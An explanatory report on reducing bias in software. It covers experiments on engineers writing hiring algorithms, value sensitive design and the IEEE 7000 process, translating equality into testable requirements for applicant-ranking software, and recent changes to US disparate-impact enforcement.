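The benefit to engineers who understood the paper is less certain than it looks, because the researchers randomised who received it, not who understood it. Engineers who can follow a paper on sampling may already be better at building algorithms. Likewise, those who did not follow the advice may have been weaker programmers from the start. But a manager who hands out guidance cannot choose who will understand it either, and has to plan for the whole team.

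Someone who only half understands weighting can also misuse it. Giving a few people large weights makes the predictions depend heavily on them, which raises the variance. Weighting also assumes that the people in the sample resemble the missing people they represent. If most of the women in a sample did badly at mathematics, counting each of them four times will not make up for the missing women who did well.

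### Whether it matters who writes the code

Cowgill and colleagues also tested the idea that biased programmers cause biased software. They found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities, or engineers who scored low on an implicit association test wrote less biased algorithms. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link men with careers and women with family.

This evidence is stronger for gender than for race. Women made up 29% of the engineers, a little over a hundred people. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, roughly twenty people spread over four groups, so the experiment was very unlikely to detect a difference in their code.

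In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, a survey of 217 software practitioners by Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns about their employers' software more often than others did. This is compatible with the hiring experiment's result because the two studies measured different things. Someone can be quicker to see that a product may harm people like her and still have no better way to repair a skewed dataset. In the hiring experiment, the data were also the main source of the problem, and every engineer in a group received the same kind.

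The engineers' demographics did matter for teams. Two men's algorithms tended to make errors on the same people, while the errors of a man's and a woman's algorithm were uncorrelated. Averaging two algorithms' predictions therefore helped more when a man had written one and a woman the other. If two algorithms' errors have the same variance and a correlation of r, averaging their predictions multiplies the error variance by (1 + r) / 2. The variance halves if the errors are uncorrelated, but falls by only a tenth if their correlation is 0.8.

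This is again mostly a gain in accuracy. If both algorithms underrate women by 10 points, so does their average. The researchers averaged predictions by formula and did not watch mixed teams at work, so the finding doesn't show whether colleagues would persuade one another to look for bias. The finding is easy to misread. The technology news site VentureBeat had to correct the headline and text of its report on the study, which now says that individual engineers were more or less equally biased.

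### Warnings at the moment of decision

No replication of the four-group experiment appears to have been published, and Cowgill's CV (2026) lists the study only as a 2020 conference paper. Most participants were early in their careers, and they wrote by hand the kind of code many engineers would now leave to an AI model. Later experiments have tested more specific prompts in small samples and found encouraging results.

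Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024), in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, asked 51 data scientists to build models for deciding on loans in a computational notebook, a program for writing and running code step by step. Throughout the task, an add-on called Retrograde notified some participants of possible bias. It notified others only at the end, and the rest not at all. The notifications led participants to deal with missing data, to avoid using protected characteristics such as race to make predictions, and to reduce differences in how well their models worked across groups.

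The experiment in *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* was smaller still, with 34 participants and a ten-minute task on mortgage data. The intervention group saw a warning when they selected race, gender or ethnicity as an input, and charts explaining the finished model. They used fewer sensitive inputs than participants who saw only performance figures, and their models had a much smaller gap between demographic groups in the share of deserving applicants approved. Because the intervention group received both the warning and the charts, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

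These tools may have worked better than the reminder in the hiring experiment because they pointed to a particular choice while the engineer could still change it. Both experiments were short, though, and engineers might stop paying attention to a warning after dismissing it many times. Removing race or gender from the inputs is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other inputs can contain much of the same information.

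Training that includes practice may have more effect than a page of advice. In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), a workshop reduced optimism and anchoring (sticking to one's first idea) in decisions about how to structure software. Practitioners improved more than students. The workshop addressed errors of reasoning, not discrimination, so the result shows only that a workshop can change how experienced developers argue about a design.

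Even willing engineers may not know what to measure. In *Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning*, Musolesi (2025) gave tasks to 22 practitioners who had little experience with bias and interviewed them. They had trouble applying definitions of fairness, choosing a measure that suited the context and balancing a model's performance against the reduction of bias, and a warning or a sense of responsibility does not resolve these difficulties.

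### Choosing between training, better data and a requirement

The manager of the dictation software described earlier, whose team has recordings from 95 men and five women, has good reason to spend first on recordings of more women, from the wards where doctors will use the product. In the hiring experiment, better data reduced bias more reliably than advice did, and engineers worked harder when they had it. A reminder costs almost nothing and may make the software more accurate, but she should not count it as a measure against bias. If she pays for technical training, she also needs someone to check that the team has applied it correctly, because engineers who received advice and did not follow it did worse than those who got only a reminder.

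None of the three main experiments tested a written requirement for equal treatment. The hiring experiment came closest, because Cowgill and Dell'Acqua planned to randomly assign students one of two pass marks for accuracy. But an algorithm can reach an overall pass mark despite large errors for women if its errors for men are small enough. The same design could easily include a direct test. Half of the engineers would have to meet both the pass mark and a limit on the difference in average error between women and men, and the researchers would compare the two groups' algorithms.

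Until someone runs that test, the case for a written requirement rests on reasoning. A requirement would settle in advance which gap to measure, a choice Musolesi's practitioners found hard, and would show when an improvement in accuracy had not helped women. It cannot replace better data, because software checked on a skewed sample can meet the requirement and still be biased. The manager therefore needs representative recordings to check the requirement, even if she decides she cannot afford enough of them for training.

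## Finding out who is affected and what they value

A manager who wants representative recordings must decide whom they should represent. Women and men are an obvious comparison for dictation software, but the software could also work badly for doctors who trained abroad or who stammer. A team that relies on its own guesses will test only the groups it already had in mind. Value sensitive design includes methods for identifying more of the affected groups before anyone writes a requirement. Since 2021, engineers have also been able to follow IEEE 7000, a standard that sets out a formal process with similar steps.

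### Listing the people a product affects

Friedman advises designers to start from a value, a technology or a context of use, whichever is most central to their work. Designers then list the direct and indirect stakeholders, with the harms and benefits for each group. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) explains that they next match these to values and look for conflicts between the values.

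A team working on equality needs one more step, because roles such as "doctor" and "patient" hide differences among the people in them. The full procedure could look like this:

1. List the direct stakeholders. They include people who work with the product's output, so a nurse who reads the dictated notes belongs here as well as the doctor.
2. List the indirect stakeholders, such as patients.
3. Within each role, ask which groups the product could serve worse, and why. The characteristics named in discrimination law are a good start, but the team should add traits that matter for this product, such as accent.
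4. Write down the possible harms and benefits for each group and the values at stake, then ask members of the group what the team has got wrong or missed.
5. Record the result, including who raised each point and which groups the team decided to leave out.

For the dictation software, part of the record might look like this before the team has spoken to anyone:

| Stakeholders | Group the software could serve worse | Possible harm | Values |
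|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (direct) | Those with accents that are rare in the training recordings | Extra time spent on corrections | Equality |
| Doctors (direct) | Those who stammer | Having to go back to typing | Equality, accessibility |
| Nurses (direct) | Those reading in a second language | Failing to spot a wrong word | Safety |
| Patients (indirect) | Those with names the software often gets wrong | Notes filed under another person | Safety, equality |
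| Typists (indirect) | Those who would struggle to find other work | Losing their job | Livelihood |

### Conceptual, empirical and technical investigations

Value sensitive design divides the work into three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more. In a conceptual investigation, the team thinks through whom the product affects and what each value means in this case, for example whether equality between doctors means equal numbers of wrong words or equal time spent on corrections.

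An empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys and observation to find out what stakeholders care about and what they would give up if they could not have everything. According to *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019), a technical investigation examines how the properties of a technology and of alternative designs support or hinder the values the team has identified. For example, software that adapts to each doctor's voice might work better for unusual accents, but the hospital would have to store recordings of its staff, which would affect their privacy.

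The team can use each investigation to correct the others. Suppose interviews reveal that several doctors with strong accents have stopped using the software. Error rates among current users exclude these doctors, so the team has to revisit its idea of equality and decide how to count former users.

### Scenarios, cards, and dams and flows

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes fourteen methods, and a later review by Friedman and Hendry covers seventeen. Stakeholder analysis, the listing described above, is usually the natural place to start. Other methods help a team think of effects it has missed or choose between design options.

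A value scenario is a short, detailed story about people living with the proposed technology. It should include indirect stakeholders and not assume that everything goes well. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) recommends combining scenarios with interviews, because scenarios can reveal misuse, conflicts between values and long-term effects that people might otherwise overlook.

A scenario for the dictation software could be set five years after release, when the hospital has dismissed its typists and compares doctors by the number of notes they finish. A doctor whose accent the software handles badly stays late to correct her notes, and eventually leaves details out. Her patients get worse care and she gets a poor rating. The team would ask which parts of its design make this possible. A test of error rates before release would show the gap in accuracy, but not how the hospital might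 use the software.

Envisioning Cards are a set of printed prompts that designers draw from during a discussion. They use four criteria, which *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021) gives as stakeholder, time, value and pervasiveness. For the dictation software, these could lead to questions such as:

- **Stakeholder:** Who might hear the recordings besides the doctor who made them?
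- **Time:** Who will correct the notes once the hospital no longer employs typists?
- **Value:** What would doctors lose if the software learned to recognise each of them by voice?
- **Pervasiveness:** If every hospital used this software, where could a doctor whom it serves badly go to work?

*Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) summarises value dams and flows, a method for choosing between design options. Designers drop an option if even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to it (a dam), and favour an option if enough stakeholders like it (a flow). The team has to set both thresholds, and should do so before it sees stakeholders' answers.

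Overall percentages can hide a small group's objections. Suppose a hospital asks 200 doctors about storing all their recordings indefinitely, and sets the dam at 10%. Eight of the ten doctors who stammer object strongly because colleagues might listen. If nobody else objects, the option passes because only 4% of all the doctors oppose it, even though 80% of those who stammer do. A team concerned with equality should also calculate the percentage within each group. In a group of ten, though, a single objection reaches 10%, so it makes more sense to talk to that person than to apply the rule mechanically.

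Teams can also use the method without counting. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) proposes workshops for designing chatbots in which participants place draft requirements on one side of a canvas. They discuss conflicts, change the wording and move a requirement across the "dam" when they agree on it. This lets people explain their objections, but someone junior or outnumbered may find it harder to object aloud than on a survey form.

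### The IEEE 7000 process

Teams must decide which of these methods to use and in what order. IEEE approved a more formal process in June 2021 as IEEE 7000, and two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Its use is voluntary. According to Technology and Society, an IEEE publication, the working group answered over a thousand comments before IEEE approved the seventh draft.

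*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) gives a detailed account of the process. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and Till Winkler was a member, so they know the standard well but are not independent judges of it. The Value Lead has a central role and knows enough about ethics and engineering to guide a project through the process. Engineers, managers and product staff share the work, so the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics". The table draws on this account and an earlier one, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020).

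| Stage | Who does the work | What they do | What they leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Project team | Describe the product, its data flows, suppliers, stakeholders and settings of use | Concept of operations, with a description of each context |
| Value elicitation | Stakeholder representatives and project team, guided by the Value Lead | Name possible effects and the values behind them; the Value Lead groups the answers | Clusters of related values |
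| Ranking | Executives and stakeholder representatives | Put the clusters in order of importance | Ranked list and a public mission statement that leaders sign |
| Ethical value requirements | Value Lead and project team | Fill gaps from law and philosophy, then say what each value requires | Value Register |
| Risk-based design | Engineers and managers | Identify what could prevent each requirement from being met, and counter it | System requirements linked to the register |

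The Value Lead elicits values by asking participants questions based on three ethical theories. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, so participants name the good and bad effects the product would have if many people used it. Virtue ethics is about good character, so they consider how the product might change people's habits and personalities. Duty ethics is about principles that everyone should follow, so they say which of their own principles the product could support or undermine. A project can add a question from the philosophical or religious tradition of the place where people will use the product.

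The standard has seven criteria for ranking the values, including whether the product is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the priorities. None mentions equality by name. But a stakeholder may bring it up, and the team also has to consider existing ethical guidelines. Spiekermann and Winkler add laws and human rights agreements to these.

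An ethical value requirement is something the organisation or product must do for the sake of a value. In van de Poel's values hierarchy, it could be a norm or a design requirement, depending on how precisely the team words it. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend adding testable thresholds. The team enters the requirement in the Value Register under a number that links it to its value, so an auditor can later trace why a feature exists.

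In the last stage, engineers look for threats to each requirement and choose a control for each threat. If the dictation software must work equally well for doctors with regional accents, one threat is an update trained mostly on speakers from the capital. A possible control is to repeat the accent test before every update. Where health or other critical values are at stake, the team also assesses how likely and how damaging each threat is and documents the remaining risk. Some requirements need only a decision by management.

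A team can complete all these stages without learning how to measure fairness. According to its scope statement, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy.

### A telemedicine company that put equality first

Spiekermann and Winkler tried out their method with a start-up that planned to let patients speak to a general practitioner by video. The doctor would make a first diagnosis and refer the patient to a specialist whom other doctors rated highly. The company's business plan contained 12 values, such as efficiency, convenience and flexibility.

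The project named 20 stakeholders. The direct stakeholders included old people without internet access, and uninsured members of foreign minorities who did not speak the national language. The project sensibly included people who could not yet use the service, since a list of expected customers would have left them out. Young doctors were indirect stakeholders because they had not had time to earn good ratings.

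Stakeholder representatives used the questions from the three ethical theories to identify 253 possible positive effects and 214 negative ones. Naming and grouping them took several days and produced 14 clusters of values. Spiekermann and Winkler recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the service a platform where doctors helped each other with difficult cases. The chief executive chose equality instead, so that every patient could reach a good specialist regardless of money or insurance.

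Because of this choice, the team concluded that the service had to include poor and uninsured people and those without a computer. It also had to keep doctors from seeing information that might lead them to give some patients less care, for example by leaving insurance status off the doctor's screen. Finally, the service needed specialists who would accept its patients. No change to the software could achieve this, so the company had to find specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price.

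The method changed the plan in this case, but Spiekermann and Winkler do not report whether the company built the service this way or whether uninsured patients got better care. In 2022 they wrote that a telemedicine company's managers had been reluctant to change its mission because they had already fixed its business purpose. It is also unclear how many patients took part. In the 2022 article, they credit innovation management students with finding the harms and benefits of a Viennese telemedicine start-up, apparently the same one. Students can imagine being uninsured but may not know what uninsured patients would notice first.

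### What people find when they use different ethical theories

*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, which Spiekermann wrote with Kathrin Bednar, compares the values people identified using each of the three theories. The participants were 71 master's students in information systems in Vienna, who had about six hours of teaching on the theories before they began. Working alone, 24 of them analysed a fictional smart teddy bear and 12 a fictional app for bicycle couriers. The other 35 worked in pairs on a real telemedicine platform.

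The students came up with 1,264 ideas, which covered 113 different values and virtues. The researchers sorted these into intrinsic values, which are good in themselves (such as health); instrumental values, which are useful for something else (such as ease of use); and virtues, which are good character traits (such as patience).

| Theory | Ideas | Different values and virtues | Most common kind of idea |
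|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 583 | 78 | Instrumental values (47.3%) |
| Virtue ethics | 386 | 79 | Virtues (66.3%) |
| Duty ethics | 295 | 74 | Intrinsic values (56.9%) |

Students produced almost twice as many ideas with utilitarianism as with duty ethics, but hardly any more distinct values, because they often repeated familiar ones such as privacy and health. They identified 44 of the 47 virtues when answering the virtue question. Using several theories therefore seems worthwhile, at least if a team wants variety.

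None of the theories reliably led students to name equality. In the telemedicine analysis, 27.8% of teams (about five) named it in response to the duty question, and fewer than 20% did in response to either of the other questions. For the teddy bear and the courier app, fewer than 20% named it with any theory, although a talking toy could easily fail to understand a child with a speech impairment. Social values, the category that includes equality, made up only 10.5% of all ideas, while about half concerned the individual.

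All the students answered the duty question last, when they may have been running out of ideas, but it also produced the fewest in an earlier pilot, where it came second. The main comparison also had no group that looked for values without any theory. Spiekermann and Winkler say the approach finds ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development methods. But the students' ordinary planning exercise covered product features and competitors, while the ethical questions were directly about harm, so a large difference is unsurprising.

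Giving stakeholders a list of values that includes equality may narrow what they look for. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students who studied a system that tracks customers' location in a fashion shop aimed at older people. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and picked privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, which had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, decided that helpfulness was the most important value. Either the list or the visit could explain the difference. A reasonable compromise is to begin with open questions and then ask which groups the product could serve worse.

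### Objections and replies

Critics have long complained that value sensitive design lacks an ethical theory for deciding which values matter. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that it cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims", as *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) recounts. Friedman and Hendry deliberately leave the method open to any ethical theory, so that the people on a project can decide what makes a value moral. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* instead uses virtue ethics, while Spiekermann and Winkler follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who thought that values form a natural hierarchy. They rank respect above efficiency, because one can always ask what efficiency is good for.

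Scheler's hierarchy helps a team defend equality against efficiency. It helps less when equality competes with knowledge or safety, which people also value for their own sake. In the telemedicine case, the chief executive had to choose. Teams working on equality are in a better position than most, because discrimination law sets limits that stakeholders' preferences cannot override.

Another objection is that designers choose who gets heard. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out that value sensitive design lets researchers decide which stakeholders take priority, and that unexamined intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to already marginalised communities. Even people who are included may fall silent, and *Designing for Human Rights in AI* treats this as a reason to step back and check that everyone can still take part.

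Spiekermann and Winkler reply that teams should include critics of the product and organisations that speak for minorities, let everyone question claims on equal terms, and record disagreements in the Value Register. The record makes a poor choice easier to spot later, but it leaves out the disagreements of people the team never invited. Choosing core values by how often they come up, as the telemedicine project did, can also work against small groups, because a problem that affects few people will tend to come up rarely. Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge this risk and tell the Value Lead to use judgment as well as counts, which returns some of the discretion to one person.

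Product teams may also lack the time or authority to do any of this. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the approach would mean an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, though he would use it again. Managers considering the approach have little independent evidence to guide them. In *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen (2024) describe a plan to test a set of tools against a control group and have experts judge the finished systems, but they had not yet run the experiment.

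In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) argues that most tools for ethical design assume that workers have the power to change a product. He describes how Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company, and a colleague objected to helping a client involved in harming migrant families. Their immediate manager supported them, but a senior executive told them, in effect, to do their jobs, and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client. Francine had already noticed the problem and spoken up, so a better method for finding stakeholders would not have changed the outcome.

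IEEE 7000 addresses the need for authority by involving senior managers from the start. But ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledges that the standard is easier to apply where leaders are already committed to ethical values and willing to provide time and resources, so teams without such leaders will find it harder to apply. Wong suggests redesigning the company's own processes, including the privacy and security reviews that many products go through. For instance, a company that requires a security review before releasing software could ask for the list of affected groups at the same meeting.

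## Turning equality into norms and written requirements

Once a team has a list of affected groups, it still has to decide what equality requires for them. Van de Poel designed the values hierarchy for this step and set it out in *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), a book chapter whose main example is housing for laying hens. The example is a useful place to start because governments translated a value into numerical requirements, and because people can object at every level of the hierarchy.

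### From animal welfare to square centimetres

The designers of battery cages, rows of small cages for laying hens, wanted to produce eggs efficiently, so their requirements covered things like the number of eggs per hen and the amount of feed the hens ate. Critics later complained that the cages neglected animal welfare, and designers then had to respect that value too. But "animal welfare" is too abstract to measure a cage against.

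Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural surroundings, made the value more specific by identifying what hens need to do. Governments then wrote requirements based on those needs. The table shows part of the resulting hierarchy, with figures from the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by Van de Poel.

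| Level | Hen housing |
|---|---|
| Value | Animal welfare |
| Norms | Enough living space; a nest for laying; freedom to scratch and take dust baths; a perch to rest on |
| Design requirements for living space | At least 450 cm² of floor per hen; a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area |

An inspector can check both requirements with a tape measure. They are not generous, since 450 cm² is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper.

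Before writing any norm, someone has to decide what welfare means, a step Van de Poel calls conceptualising the value. The ethologists took it to mean that hens can meet the needs they would have in nature. Someone else might take it to mean how hens feel, and measure their stress instead. The Delft Design for Values Institute criticises the diagram for having no level for this choice and proposes adding one. The criticism is fair, because people who disagree about what welfare is may otherwise argue about how many centimetres a requirement should specify.

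### Why the numbers are a judgement

The figure of 450 cm² can't be deduced from the value of animal welfare, or even from the norm that hens should have enough living space, so two people can accept the norm and reasonably defend different figures. According to *In het belang van het dier*, a Dutch work on farm animal welfare, European ministers decided in 1999 to replace the 450 cm² cage with a roomier one. In a 2020 lecture that Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes, Van de Poel used the same value in his example but gave the requirement as 1,100 cm², more than double the earlier figure.

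Van de Poel gives two tests for judging the step from a value to norms. Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together must be a sufficient one. "Hens should lay more eggs" fails the first test because a farmer can pursue it without caring about the hens. "Hens should have enough living space" passes the first test but fails the second on its own, because a hen with plenty of space may still have nowhere to nest. To turn norms into requirements, the designer has to be more specific about where each requirement applies, what it should achieve and what people must do. Van de Poel also suggests checking the whole hierarchy by asking whether meeting the requirements would count as respecting the value.

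Designers can also work upwards. They take a requirement and ask for the sake of what they are pursuing it, then ask the same about the answer, until they reach something they value for itself. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* lists four forms that the answer can take, all from Van de Poel's chapter. For software that ranks job applicants, they might look like this:

- The requirement is a means to the norm. Hiding names from recruiters is a means to ignoring applicants' sex.
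- It is a goal that contributes to the value. Overlooking fewer suitable women contributes to equality.
- It makes the norm achievable without contributing to it directly. Recording applicants' sex lets an employer compare results for women and men, though the record itself helps nobody.
- It removes an obstacle. Dropping a penalty for career breaks removes one that affects more women than men.

A good value does not justify every norm or requirement derived from it. Suppose a team requires half of its training data to come from women, to reduce errors about women. If the additional data do not reduce those errors, the requirement loses its justification, however much equality matters.

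### Four norms for ranking job applicants

Imagine that a logistics company uses software to rank applicants for shift supervisor jobs in its warehouses. The software scores each application, and recruiters interview the people near the top. Everyone involved says they want equality between women and men, but they could have any of four norms in mind:

1. Ignore sex. The software treats an application the same way whether a woman or a man sent it.
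2. Equal selection rates. Women who apply are as likely to get an interview as men who apply.
3. Equal error rates. The software overlooks suitable women no more often than suitable men.
4. Remove barriers. Nothing in the hiring process puts women at a disadvantage unless the job requires it.

The table turns each norm into a requirement. The figures are placeholders that the company would have to justify.

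| Norm | Scope | Data | Measure | Owner | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore sex | Every version of the software | 1,000 past applications, each with a copy in which only the name, title and pronouns suggest the other sex | Both applications in every pair get the same score | Supplier's head of testing | Supplier holds back the version until it passes |
| Equal selection rates | All applicants in each six-month period | Applicants' sex, from a voluntary form that the software never receives | Interview rates for women and men differ by at most 5 percentage points | Employer's head of recruitment | Recruiters stop using the ranking until they find and fix the cause |
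| Equal error rates | Applicants who could do the job | Applications from 300 women and 300 men whom two assessors judged suitable without seeing their scores | The shares of suitable women and men ranked too low for an interview differ by at most 5 points | Supplier's lead data scientist | Supplier corrects the model; employer interviews the people it missed |
| Remove barriers | The advertisement, the form and every criterion the software scores | A list of the job's tasks, and interviews with women who gave up partway through applying | Each criterion that lowers women's average score has a written link to a task, and nobody has found an equally good criterion that lowers it less | Warehouse operations manager | Employer drops or replaces the criterion and rescores current applicants |

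Software can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Software that lowers scores for years out of work will pass the first test, as it would with the paired candidates in the hiring experiment, even if most of the applicants with career breaks are women. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this kind from 2016, in which Amazon's delivery software excluded some neighbourhoods with African American communities from a free delivery service, although it did not use customers' ethnicity.

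Equal selection rates would expose the effect of the career breaks, but the company could also meet that requirement by interviewing women at random. And if the women who apply are less likely than the men to have supervised staff before, software that assesses experience accurately will select a smaller share of them and fail the requirement. The third requirement avoids this problem because it covers only suitable applicants, but it relies on the assessors to judge who is suitable. If they think a supervisor needs a commanding voice, software that reproduces their prejudice will appear to make no errors.

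The fourth norm has the widest scope, and the engineer has the least control over it. She can delete a criterion, but she can't change a night-shift rota that deters parents from applying, so the table lists the operations manager as responsible.

People who disagree about the norm may still agree on a requirement. Van de Poel calls this an overlapping consensus, a term he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. A manager who wants the software to judge only ability and a colleague who wants more women in supervisory jobs could both support dropping the penalty for career breaks. Where they can't agree, they can at least use the hierarchy to find out whether they differ about the meaning of equality, the norm or only the five points.

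Requirements can also conflict with other values. The second requirement needs data on applicants' sex, which seems to threaten privacy. Van de Poel suggests trying to specify the values differently. The conflict is real if privacy means collecting no personal information, but a voluntary form may satisfy both values if privacy only requires consent. He also warns that this can relax a value too far. For example, an applicant has not freely consented if she fears that refusing will count against her.

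### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law already imposes some of these norms, so the company cannot choose freely among them. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A minimum height for supervisors, for example, applies to everyone but excludes more women than men.

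European Union law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination at work. An employer who uses a rule that disadvantages women has to show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, even if the employer did not mean to exclude women.

The corresponding terms in the United States are disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, summarises how such claims have worked:

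1. The worker shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The ban on direct discrimination corresponds roughly to the norm of ignoring sex, and the ban on indirect discrimination to the norm of removing barriers. Unequal selection rates are evidence that a barrier may exist, but they are not automatically illegal. Since 1991, US law has also barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by sex or race, so the logistics company could not close a gap by adding points to women's scores.

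### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement as low a priority as possible. The agencies went considerably further in 2026:

- In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional. The EEOC enforces federal law on job discrimination.
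- In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.
- In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
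- In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, which Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, describes as setting out best practices for employers.
- In December, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers. It had used these data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, as Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, explains. The commission also approved a final rule withdrawing its guidelines on selection procedures and adverse impact, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

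Title VII remains in force despite these decisions. Applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions do not bind the courts, and many states have similar laws. But applicants can expect little federal help with such claims, and judges may adopt the Office's proposed narrower reading. Knappenberger reports that under this reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well.

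A company that hires in both Ohio and Germany could therefore face quite different legal minimums. The fourth requirement in the table would go well beyond the narrower American reading but would be close to what German law already requires.

The main argument for the retreat is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race, which is itself discrimination. This argument has some merit, because a recruiter whose bonus depends on equal selection rates could meet the target by quietly favouring one group. But the traditional test never required equal numbers, and employers could keep a criterion if they had a good reason for it. Looking for intent also works poorly with software, because a program that learns from past hiring decisions may mark down applicants with career breaks even if nobody at the supplier wanted to exclude women.

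The two sides can agree on every measurement and still disagree about which norm equality requires, so more testing will not settle this dispute. An engineer who picks a fairness formula from a software library takes a side, perhaps without knowing it. People who can be held accountable for the choice, such as the employer's leaders, should make it after getting legal advice and hearing from applicants. Before they choose, the engineer should show them how each norm would affect real applications. Somebody should also write down who chose the norm and why. At Van de Poel's 2020 lecture, a participant suggested keeping such translations of values into requirements in an online document that people could add to.

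### Human rights as the starting point

In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Evgeni Aizenberg and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology take their values from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They put human dignity at the top of their hierarchy of values, with equality serving dignity and non-discrimination serving equality. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, race, disability, age, language and property. Because they treat these rights as moral values and not as a body of court decisions, the requirements can go further than the law.

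Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue that people should have control over how others represent them, which would give the logistics company a norm that none of the four covers. Ranking software applies one fixed idea of a good supervisor, which applicants have to fit to get the job. The company might therefore require that rejected applicants can see the main reasons for their score and have a person review it. This would also help people whom the software disadvantages on grounds that no law lists, such as applicants who score low on a personality test because they are shy.

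They also accept that the answer may be not to use AI. If no available design meets the norms, the hierarchy shows which rights the system would fail to support. Rejecting the system would then be as normal as rejecting a car or bridge that fails certification.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven call their proposal a roadmap and leave some of the hardest questions open, including who chooses the stakeholders and how to tell whether they agree. They also recognise that other societies may start from different values. An American employer who rejects the doctrine of disparate impact could accept dignity and equality as values and still specify them as a requirement to ignore race and sex.

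### How people write fairness requirements, and how products fail them

Software engineers have only recently begun to study fairness requirements in their own right. Ramadan and colleagues give a bad example, in which loan approval software must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". This requirement does not specify whether "fairly" refers to approval rates, errors or something else. "Financial background" could include income, employment history or place of residence, each of which may stand in for a protected characteristic. The requirement also does not account for lending law. Ramadan and colleagues want a requirement to state at least whom it protects, which characteristics the system should not use to distinguish between them, which information the system may justifiably use even if a group suffers, and which notion of fairness applies.

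By this standard, the requirements for the logistics company are incomplete because they don't name the information that the company may use despite its effect on women, such as a forklift licence if supervisors have to drive forklifts. But the list from Ramadan and colleagues has no place for an owner or a remedy, and if a requirement lacks these, a test may fail without anyone having to act on it.

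They also show why the scope should cover more than one program. A bank may lawfully use nationality to calculate a risk score for money laundering. If the bank passes that score to the program that sets credit limits, nationality can affect credit even though that program never receives it. An employer could create the same problem by using the result of a background check in a ranking.

Ramadan and colleagues blame much discrimination on missing or vague requirements, but their position paper does not test the claim. Their best illustration is COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016, ProPublica journalists showed that its error rates differed between groups, and its maker replied that it was fair by other measures. A requirement agreed in advance would have settled which kind of fairness the maker had to deliver, though not which side was right.

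In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) reviewed writing on the subject from outside academic journals. They kept 65 sources from 400 search results, including blog posts, reports and technical articles, and sorted 686 passages by topic.

| Topic | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| What fairness means | Non-discrimination or equal treatment (18 passages) | Statistical criteria (8) |
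| How to manage it | Reducing bias while training a model (55) | Requirements and policy principles (14) |
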